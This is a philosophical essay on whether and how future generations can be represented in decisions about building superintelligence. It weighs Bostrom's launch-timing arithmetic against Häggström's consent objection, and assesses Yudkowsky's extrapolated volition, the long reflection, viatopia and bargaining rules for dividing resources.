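We normally call someone a representative because other people chose her and can remove her, but future people can do neither. The Welsh annual report opens with a message from Ameerah, an imagined ten-year-old living in 2050, who thanks today's Wales for being "bold". The commissioner's office invented her and decided what she would say. Walker has also said that elected politicians speak "for the millions of people not yet born", according to Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*. They may try to, but only people who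 have already been born can vote for them.

A baby, like people not yet born, can't authorise anyone to decide for it, but a court can supervise its guardian, and the baby will grow up and may complain. People born in 2150 could do no more than condemn an irreversible decision made in 2026. Their claim is therefore closer to what Miller calls a claim to consideration than to a claim to take part. It can justify appointing somebody to argue for them, perhaps with the power to make others wait. It is a poor basis for letting that person rule, because anyone could claim the backing of trillions of people who can't contradict the claim. The head of an AI company could say that future people want superintelligence soon, and a campaigner that they want it banned.

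We also don't know what future people will want. A conscientious Victorian speaking for us might have demanded large coal reserves and strict observance of Sunday. He would have been more likely to be right if he had asked for clean water and the freedom to change any laws he left behind. An advocate for people in 2150 can be fairly confident that they would not want a ruler they can't remove, but she has no idea whether they would want to upload their minds to computers. Her mandate should therefore cover their basic needs and their freedom to choose, but not what they choose.

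The philosopher Derek Parfit described a stranger difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large decisions affect which people will exist, as well as how well they live. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Building superintelligence in 2027 would change where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. After a century or so, probably nobody alive would have existed if humanity had waited.

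Suppose building advanced AI early leads to a dictatorship in which people in 2150 have restricted lives that are still worth living. A woman living there can't say that the decision made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born. If being affected by a decision means being better or worse off than you would otherwise have been, the all-affected principle gives her no claim to a say in it.

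The all-subjected principle does better here. She has to obey the dictator, and she can object to that however she came to exist. We can also owe something to future people without knowing who they will be. A headteacher owes next year's new pupils a safe building before she knows their names, and she would owe it to different children if other families moved to the area. Parfit himself thought it made no moral difference that a bad policy would harm nobody in particular. So the non-identity problem undermines one argument for representing future people, but a commissioner can still speak for whoever lives in Wales in 2050.

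Extinction is harder to deal with, because it would leave no future people with a claim. The UN declaration covers only those who will inherit the planet. An advocate who instead claimed to represent all possible people would also have to speak for the third child of every couple who stopped at two, and few people think those parents wronged anyone.

The idea of giving the unborn a say is therefore weakest for decisions that could cause human extinction, where the stakes are highest. The case against causing extinction has to rest on living people's right not to be killed and on whatever value there is in future people existing at all. Both are strong reasons, but neither depends on giving the unborn a say.

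### Seats, delays and a second chamber

Several writers have designed institutions with more power than the Welsh commissioner. In 1996 the political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving some seats in parliament for representatives of future people, elected by environmental organisations. Suppose they held five seats out of 100. If all five voted for a motion, it would need 46 votes from the other 95 members to pass, instead of the 51 it would need if they voted against it. They would therefore have real influence only over close votes.

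The weak point in Dobson's proposal is its choice of voters. Environmental groups care about the distant future, but so does Faggella, who hopes AI will replace humans. Whoever picked the organisations would be deciding what future people want. This could be avoided if every citizen had a second vote, for candidates who stand only on behalf of future people, though most citizens might use both votes in the same way.

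In 2009, the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposed that a third of legislators be able to postpone a bill until after the next election, or demand a referendum on it, if they believed it could seriously harm future people. The proposal is attractively modest, because the majority can still pass the bill if voters agree with it.

But the proposal protects future people only from harmful new laws, and in 2026 an American company needed no new law to train a more powerful model. A third of Congress could have used Ekeli's power against a bill to slow AI, by arguing that the bill would deprive future people of cures. For superintelligence, the power would work only if companies needed permission to train or deploy the most advanced systems, which a third of legislators could then delay.

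In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2020), Tyler John and William MacAskill suggest starting with research institutes inside government that study the long term. Lawmakers would have to publish assessments of how bills would affect future generations. A citizens' assembly chosen by lottery would advise on behalf of future people. In the longer run, a chamber of the legislature, also chosen by lottery, would represent them.

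Choosing members by lottery would free them from having to win the next election, but it wouldn't give them a reason to care about the next century. One remedy would be to have a similar body judge their decisions 30 years later and set their pensions accordingly. That might work for pensions policy or flood defences, but it would encourage members to gamble with extinction. If they approved a project with a 10% chance of killing everyone, they would be judged only if humanity survived, and the project would then look like a success.

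### Speaking as someone from 2060

Japanese researchers have tried to change how living people think instead of adding seats. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed Future Design, a method in which some participants speak as if they belonged to a future generation.

Saijo and three colleagues reported the main laboratory experiment in 2017. Groups of three people, each group representing a generation, took turns choosing between a selfish option and a sustainable one. The selfish option paid the group more but reduced what later groups could earn. Suppose the selfish option pays the first group 3,600 yen, the sustainable one pays 2,700, and each selfish choice cuts both payments by 900 for later groups. Four selfish groups would get 3,600, 2,700, 1,800 and 900 yen, or 9,000 in total. Four sustainable groups would get 10,800 in total, but the first group would still earn 900 more by being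 selfish.

The sustainable option was chosen by 28% of groups without a spokesperson for the future and by 60% of groups in which one member was assigned to speak for later generations. This is a large effect for such a simple change, since the spokesperson had no veto and earned nothing for persuading the others.

The researchers also tried the method outside the laboratory. In 2015 residents of Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, drew up plans for 2060. Two groups deliberated as themselves, and two imagined that they were already living in 2060. The groups then negotiated in pairs. Keishiro Hara and colleagues reported in 2019 that more than half of the measures the pairs agreed on had come from the groups speaking for the residents of 2060.

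These results are a good reason to try the method in a citizens' assembly on AI. The exercise led people to give the future more weight, though the results don't show that the speakers knew what people in 2060 would want. In the laboratory, everybody knew how the decision would affect later groups, and those groups were certain to exist. A person asked to speak about superintelligence for people in 2150 would have to guess whether anyone would be alive then. She might also picture a grateful patient whose disease AI had cured and conclude that we should hurry to develop it.

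### How much risk would living people accept?

Deciding when to build superintelligence could require weighing living people's lives against the existence of future people, whereas most political conflicts between generations are about money. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) deliberately considers only what would be best for people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that didn't kill us could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

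Let *L*₀ be the number of years an average person can expect to live without superintelligence, *L*₁ the number with it if it goes well, and *p* the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it now gives people more expected years than never building it if

(1 − *p*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀, which means *p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀, the average remaining lifespan without superintelligence, at 40 years, because life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30. For *L*₁, the average remaining lifespan with superintelligence, he assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives roughly 1,400 years. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%.

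The arithmetic is right, but the 97% assumes that a life of 1,400 years is 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom admits that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. His later models include a discount rate, which gives less weight to years further away. At 3% a year, a fairly ordinary degree of impatience, the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 as about 33, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

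He also considers waiting while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Without discounting, living people do best if the system launches in about eight months, when the risk is still 18.6%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die of other causes that year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years.

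The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives one wrong waiting time. For a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, it lists 14.3 years, the same as for a risk of 80%, but the model's assumptions give about 31 years. Those assumptions reproduce the figures on either side of it, and the error doesn't affect Bostrom's conclusions.

In a more realistic version of the model, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He stresses that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy, because a badly run pause could drive development underground or into the military.

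Living people would not agree on when to launch superintelligence. Suppose it would add 20 years to everyone's life. On this reasoning, a woman of 80 with ten years left should accept a risk of death of up to 67%, since 1 − 10/30 is 0.67. Her grandson of 20, with 60 years left, should accept no more than 25%. Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch, and that a society that prioritizes the worst off should therefore move faster. He adds that grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

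MacAskill suggested in 2019 that the votes of people under 28 should count six times as much as those of people over 67, because the young will live with the results for longer. Weighting votes this way would favour a later launch of superintelligence. But it would reduce the influence of older people, who have the least time to wait, and young people voting in their own long-term interest would still not be representing people born in 2150.

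### Adding future people to the calculation

The limits change enormously if future lives count. Suppose that for each person alive today there will be *k* future people, each living 73 years, unless superintelligence kills everyone first. Suppose also that it does nothing for them if it goes well. Building now then beats never building only if

*p* < 1,360/(1,400 + 73*k*).

| Future people for each living person | Highest acceptable risk |
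|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 61,000 (Sagan's 500 trillion people) | 0.03% |

The assumption that future people gain nothing favors the case against building. If superintelligence let the same number of people live 1,400 years each, the limit would rise back to about 95%, even with Sagan's figure. So counting future people doesn't necessarily rule out building.

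Counting people who are not yet born makes waiting look much better. Someone who would be born in a thousand years loses very little if superintelligence arrives in 2056 instead of 2027, but she will never exist if an early launch kills her ancestors. Bostrom says he showed in 2003 that very long delays could, in theory, be best if all possible future lives count.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching AGI against the danger that something else destroys humanity first. He was surprised to find that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and he worried that people who cared only about their own survival would accept higher risks. The table applies the same approach to the earlier example, comparing the best launch dates when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Other causes, such as engineered pandemics,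 are assumed to carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year.

| Whose interests count | Best delay | Risk at launch | People alive today who die of other causes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people only | 8 months | 18.6% | 2% |
| Almost entirely future people | 29 years | 0.9% | 52% |

Under the first plan, humanity would have a nearly one in five chance of dying out. Under the second, about four billion people would die before the technology that might have saved them arrived. No date suits both people alive today and people not yet born, who cannot vote.

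Neither calculation should settle the matter. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. A government that took this literally could let 100 million people die for a reduction too small to measure. Yet if we ignore future people entirely, we accept an 18.6% chance of extinction to avoid a few more years of ordinary deaths. A reader of the online version pointed out that earlier generations, reasoning in the same way, would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and most of us would probably never have existed.

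The conflict would be much less severe if fewer people died during the wait. Bostrom gives the example of a medical advance, made without superintelligence, that would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. A delay of 50 years might then suit living people too, because most of them would survive it. An advocate for future people would have good reason to support spending on ordinary medicine, and on narrower AI systems that aid it, during any pause.

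### Häggström's criticism

Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that it counts only living people, although Bostrom became known for arguing that future people matter. He doesn't think the paper's stated limits excuse this, because Bostrom chose to publish this half of the argument first. Bostrom told readers online that he wouldn't endorse counting only living people, all things considered, and that he was examining one part of a complicated question at a time. That is a fair way to do philosophy, but a company that wanted to hurry could still quote the 97% figure.

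Häggström also objects that the models measure people's welfare and mostly ignore their preferences. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and a sum of their remaining years leaves that out. He suspects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He offers no survey to support this, and it would be worth conducting one with people of different ages and in different countries before anybody assumes an answer on their behalf.

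His most serious complaint is that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent". The comparison with surgery makes consent relevant, because a surgeon who operated on a patient without asking would be committing a crime, however good the odds. Bostrom replied to a similar objection that the patient does make the final decision, and that analysing the options can help her whoever decides. He is right, but humanity, unlike a patient, has no agreed way to give or refuse permission, so in practice the surgeon would decide.

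Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Only living people could vote, so his proposal protects future people only as far as voters care about them. If voters wanted only to lengthen their own lives, they might choose the eight-month delay and leave future people with the 18.6% risk.

A representative would be most useful here. Before such a vote, she could argue for the 29-year delay, question the developers' estimates of the risk and ask to postpone the decision until they had answered. She would not need a vote. She should not be able to ask for more time indefinitely, because other dangers also threaten future people. By the fortieth year in the example, waiting another year for more research would lower the risk from superintelligence by only 0.03 percentage points, but would carry a 0.1% risk of extinction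 from something else.

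## Plans to postpone the final choice

People not yet born would probably want the freedom to change whatever we leave them, and several writers have built plans for superintelligence around this idea. They argue that nobody alive should settle the long-run future, because earlier generations would have settled it badly. For example, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky says in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* that the ancient Greeks would have told a superintelligence to seek glorious deaths in battle.

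### Four versions of the idea

The oldest of these plans is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", "were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act only where people's wishes under these conditions agreed.

In the long reflection, a plan promoted by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, people would do the thinking themselves. MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes it as "a stable state of the world where we are safe from calamity", in which people debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. Irreversible projects, such as settling other stars, would have to wait. The economist Robin Hanson, in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), quotes suggestions that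 it might take centuries or more (Ord), perhaps tens of thousands of years (Hilary Greaves and colleagues), or perhaps a million years (MacAskill, in 2018).

AI safety researchers also have a slogan that developers should not leave their fingerprints on the future. A small group might have to act quickly to prevent a catastrophe, but it should then pass the larger questions to a process that lets humanity's values keep developing. The slogan is mainly about how powerful people should behave, and it does not specify what that process should be.

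MacAskill's newer idea, viatopia, is the most general. He defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". Even if nobody yet knows what such a future would contain, he thinks a society can seek things that would help it reach almost any goal, such as scientific knowledge, material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It should also keep many futures possible and help people come to accept better arguments over time. The long reflection is one form a viatopia could take.

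| Plan | Who works out what to do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | An AI, using a model of living people | A superintelligence that reliably does what its makers intend |
| Long reflection | People, over centuries or longer | Safety from catastrophe |
| No fingerprints | A process that developers do not control | Developers willing to give up power |
| Viatopia | Left open | A society able to change course |

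### How extrapolated volition would work

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. A helpful friend who knew the diamond was in box B would give him that box instead, because Fred would have asked for it if he had known. Correcting for missing knowledge in this way is the simplest step in Yudkowsky's procedure. Another step, thinking faster, adds the conclusions Fred would reach with more time to consider the arguments.

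Fred plans to kill a man called Steve and says that Steve must be stopped from hurting people. In fact, Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. The AI would next predict that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so it would leave the plan out of Fred's volition. It would also model how people influence one another as they learn, since nobody's values develop in isolation.

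It would then check how far it could trust each prediction. Yudkowsky calls uncertainty about what someone would want "spread", and wishes that contradict one another "muddle". "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. The AI needs much less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. For example, if our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should stop people from destroying all the cheesecake, but it should not make us eat any.

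When combining people's wishes, the AI would consider how strong and clear they are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would leave a matter alone if people's wishes about it failed to cohere. For example, nearly everyone would want not to be killed by an AI that turns the world into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. If hardly anything cohered, the AI should shut down safely.

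Yudkowsky meant the result to be a starting point. It would first determine what humanity wanted to replace it with, which might be a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. He later wrote that the plan was much too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, and that he would begin with a system that performs limited tasks.

The plan would use everyone's mind as evidence, but nobody would vote, speak or hear the reasons for the outcome. It relies on hypothetical consent, which Simmons thinks cannot justify a particular ruler, and it would also be a handoff to AI. Yudkowsky says we should not believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests. He treats AI differently because humans predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering. A superintelligence might predict Fred much better than a politician could, but Fred still couldn't check whether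 its claim was true.

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. The developers could stop the AI before its final launch but never edit its conclusions. The power to stop the AI is far less dangerous than the power to steer it, but one person would still have a veto over what humanity supposedly wanted.

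### Whose wishes the AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky would begin with everyone alive, including young children, people in tribes that have never heard of AI, and cryonically frozen people if they can be revived. He would include people who have no power to object because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if the AI ignored them, and ignoring them would be a rotten thing to do.

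The example of babies shows how much this choice leaves open. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that worked only from what was already in the baby's mind might produce something very strange. To predict what the baby would want as an adult, the AI would have to assume an upbringing, and other people's ideas about children would determine which one.

He leaves out non-human animals and the dead at the start. An extrapolated animal might have wishes that people would find appalling, he argues, and if humans ought to include animals, their own improved wishes would lead them to do so. He thinks most people would gain little from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objected could protect them. He argues similarly that the living could add the dead later.

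He also notes that neither the dead nor animals can withdraw their support from the project. This explains why a developer might get away with excluding them, but not why it would be fair. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique, calls the choice of minds arbitrary and asks about animals, the dead and people who might have been born but never were. "Everyone alive" is a simple boundary that many people could accept, which is useful when the alternative is a fight over whom to include. But the boundary problem remains, because even if extrapolated humans decided to admit chimpanzees, no chimpanzee would have taken part in that decision.

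People who have a say could also take it away from others. Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that a selfish 80% might vote to exclude a kinder 20%. He refused to prevent this with a bill of rights because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

As a check, he later suggested that the AI also extrapolate the wishes of those who had contributed to building it, weighted by their contributions, and let them accept or reject the worldwide result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. If they rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. The contributors could therefore block a terrible result without being able to impose their own plan. But an investor in California would have a veto that a farmer in Nigeria lacked, which resembles the unequal votes in Bostrom's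 plan for selling shares in AGI.

### When reflection leaves people divided

People might still disagree after a thousand years of thought, and they would then need a rule for deciding what to do. Majority vote is the most familiar rule, but it can leave the minority with nothing.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an alternative that Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. It was designed for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right, and she does what the delegates decide.

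Their example is Kira, who is choosing dinner. She puts 40% probability on the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie she would enjoy most. She puts 30% on a view that counts vertebrates but not clams, which favours linguine with clams, and 10% on one that counts all animals, which favours lentil curry. The last 20% goes to a rule against ever eating pork. If she follows her likeliest theory, she eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she has the clams, which have a 50% chance of being permissible. If she also weighs how much is at stake according to each theory, she probably orders the curry.

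In the moral parliament, the delegates first bargain, trade votes and propose compromises. Newberry and Ord would then prefer to decide by a lottery weighted by each option's votes, so that no faction can ignore the others. Society could use the same procedure, with the number of people who hold each view in place of Kira's probabilities. A lottery that included extinction would still be as dangerous as the one in the 100-person vote, so the parliament would need limits on which options it could vote on.

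In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, Tyler John calls the general aim "deep democracy" and proposes aligning AGI with it. He defines it as "a process that is arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". The outcome would depend on how many people cared about something and how much they cared, and even very unusual values would keep some place in the future. John argues that this also protects against moral error, because if one view turns out to be vastly better than the rest, a future shared among many views will probably include some of what it recommends. The definition is attractive, but it describes what a good process would achieve without specifying one, and different processes that fit it give different results.

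A simpler way to accommodate every view is to divide resources among them. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, splitting money between causes according to how plausible they find the underlying moral theories. Bargaining also lets groups look for uses of the resources that suit more than one of them.

### Dividing 100 star systems

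Suppose after a long reflection humanity has 100 uninhabited star systems to use. Half of all people want human cities in them, 30% want to leave them as wilderness, and 20% want to fill them with digital minds. Each group scores one point for every system used exactly as it wishes. A system that mixes human cities with digital minds scores 0.8 points each for the city and digital-minds groups and nothing for the wilderness group.

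The cities group has half the vote, so one more voter would give it a majority and let it take everything. Otherwise it would need a partner, and it could agree with the digital-minds group to make every system mixed. Those two groups would then score 80 each, and the wilderness group would still get nothing.

Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, chooses the deal with the largest product of everyone's gains over what they would have if talks failed. If every person counts equally, the groups' sizes become exponents. With scores *u* and fallback scores *d*, the deal maximises

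(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^0.5 × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^0.3 × (*u*₃ − *d*₃)^0.2.

| Rule | Cities (50%) | Wilderness (30%) | Digital minds (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional division | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Nash bargaining, if failure means proportional division | 57.5 | 34.5 | 32 |
| Nash bargaining, if failure means nobody uses the systems | 56 | 30 | 56 |

In the first bargain, 25.5 systems have only human cities, 34.5 stay wild and 40 are mixed. (Systems can be split.) Everyone does better than under proportional division. In the second, 70 systems are mixed and 30 stay wild, and the digital-minds group scores 56 instead of 32. The people and their wishes are the same in both bargains, so whoever decides what happens when talks fail has great power over the deal. The second fallback is also unrealistic, because the wilderness group would be delighted if nobody used the systems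 and would have no reason to agree to anything else.

Even the first bargain assumes that all three groups must agree. If each group already owned its share, the two that like mixed systems could pool their 70 without the third group's agreement. By the same formula, they would score about 61 and 37, and the wilderness group would keep its 30. Ordinary trade could therefore achieve much of what deep democracy promises, if the original shares were fair.

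Threats can make bargaining much worse. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in using a lottery as the fallback. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad for the others as their ideal future would be good. If talks failed and the lottery gave that group a 1% chance of ruling, its expected value to everyone else would be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would rather give up all the resources than risk it. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the lottery as a starting point. Refusing to recognise cruelty as a bargaining asset would also solve the problem, but would require a definition of cruelty.

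Dividing resources also fails when people care about what others do with their shares. Someone who thinks it monstrous to create digital minds that suffer will still object if it happens in a distant star system that belongs to someone else. Division is also hard to undo. Yudkowsky opposed starting with a separate future for each person because a collective process can divide resources later, while people with private shares might never agree to recombine them.

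### Somebody has to keep order

A long reflection needs protection from war, dangerous technology and anyone who wants to act before it ends. Hanson thinks this would require something worth calling a "world government". Many small choices add up within decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. He also expects people to grow used to a static world of debate and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

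Defenders can reply that only a few acts need to wait, such as causing extinction, setting up a permanent dictatorship or launching an AI that nobody can switch off. Medicine, cities and music could go on changing. This is a good answer to the objection that society would have to stand still. But guardians would still need the power to find and stop a secret AI project, and they would decide which acts were too irreversible to allow. With enough effort people can reverse almost anything except extinction, so the list could be very short or very long, depending on how hard to undo an act must be before the guardians forbid it.

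Another reply is that the alternatives may be worse, since unrestrained competition could also end in dictatorship or extinction. This supports a short period of protection more strongly than a long one. Suppose the guardians have a 0.1% chance each year of seizing power permanently. The total risk is about 10% over a century, 63% over 1,000 years, and almost 100% over 10,000 years. To keep the total below 10% for 10,000 years, the annual risk would have to be less than about one in 95,000. No constitution, including that of the United States at under 250 years old, has lasted long enough to show that it could meet that standard.

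### Competitors may not wait

A country that pauses to deliberate may lose to one that doesn't. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill accepts that the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma over slowing down. He is still fairly hopeful, partly because he thinks neither country's leaders would want to risk their own position in an economy that doubled every six months.

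He also thinks superintelligence would create enough wealth to make sharing attractive. A country with an 80% chance of winning everything should much prefer a guaranteed 80% share, because the remaining fifth would add little to an enormous fortune. Its rival should likewise prefer a guaranteed 20% share to a 20% chance of winning everything. This reasoning applies better to leaders who want prosperity than to leaders who want to dominate, because two countries can't both dominate.

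Spies would probably discover cheating, so the two countries would face the choice repeatedly. With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a country that cheated would gain one point immediately and lose two in each later round, once the other side raced too. If there is always more than a one-in-three chance of another round, a country can expect to lose more than it gains by cheating. But if a single round of racing could produce a superintelligence that won permanently, there might be no later round.

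If AI sped up events enough, societies could face permanent choices before a long reflection had begun. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century's changes happening ten times as fast, which would compress the Cuban missile crisis into 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been far riskier. Societies also can't leave everything to wiser AI later, because rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have much less reason to agree afterwards.

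### Reflection may not settle anything

The hope behind all these plans is that better thinking brings people closer to agreement. It sometimes does, because some disagreements come from factual mistakes. Yudkowsky adds that hatreds tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

Other disagreements could grow. Two people who both want to reduce suffering agree about anaesthetics today, but if they could design whole worlds, one might create as many happy people as possible and the other might create nobody, in case some of them suffered. They could disagree in this way without either making a factual mistake. The order in which people heard the arguments might also affect their conclusions, and Yudkowsky allows that different reasonable starting rules could lead to different stable conclusions.

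People might also be bad at reflecting, however long they had. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are currently too flawed to build very powerful technologies, partly because they are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are. It suggests a long process of correcting those flaws, which might fail. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the opposite concern, that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. A society that tried nothing new would have little evidence about which of its ideas worked.

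These doubts are serious objections to a plan that ends only when everyone agrees. They matter less for viatopia, because a society can avoid catastrophe and keep its options open without ever agreeing on a destination. It still needs a way to act while people disagree, and the example of the star systems shows how much the outcome depends on the method it chooses.

### Waiting is also a decision

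The developers of extrapolated volition would choose the starting population, the definition of "knew more" and the test for agreement. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2004: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." No procedure is neutral between someone who wants an open future and someone who believes that God has already revealed what it should contain, so a developer who chose the procedure would also influence the outcome.

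Some people would bear most of the burden of waiting. Delaying AI itself could deprive living people of cures. Someone who thinks the long-run future should contain no suffering might not want to leave torture among the options. People born 5,000 years into a long reflection would not have chosen it. Forethought quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", since the earth belongs to the living. On that view, a 10,000-year reflection would need more than 500 renewals.

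Postponement still has an important advantage, because people who wait can later decide to act, while some actions can't be undone. This advantage exists only if people can actually end the wait, because guardians who could refuse forever to end it would be making the final choice themselves.

### What governments could do now

Nobody can yet extrapolate a person's wishes, and no institution could run a long reflection. More modest measures can keep some of the same choices open.

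Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. If AI sped up events, they could lapse after a certain amount of computation instead. Intelsat's temporary charter helped persuade other countries to join the satellite network, and MacAskill thinks a project to build AGI could use the same approach.

Expiry dates are much better for powers than for protections. A legislature can restore an agency's emergency power to shut down data centres after it lapses, but if a ban on an irreversible act lapses for a year, somebody may commit the act. A ban that came up for renewal every 20 years, with a 90% chance of passing each time, would have only a 59% chance of surviving a century. Powers should therefore end unless people renew them, while bans on irreversible acts should continue until people deliberately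 lift them, with regular reviews so that they can. MacAskill would also make early decisions about AI rights temporary. That is sensible for property or voting rules, but a conscious AI should not lose its protection from cruelty because a parliament did not vote in time. An expiry date is also useful only while somebody can enforce it against whoever holds the power.

Delaying claims on space would do less harm than delaying AI, because delaying AI could hold up medical cures. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow every other country without fighting a war. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system, and early claims to them could last for a very long time.

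Governments could ban large claims in space, require several countries to approve them, or agree on limits that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could allow scientific missions beyond the solar system but require international agreement before anyone claimed ownership there. MacAskill writes that officials rarely discuss such rules seriously, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space is very unlikely within 10 to 30 years. A short clause may therefore be easier to pass now, while few companies or governments would lose anything by accepting it.
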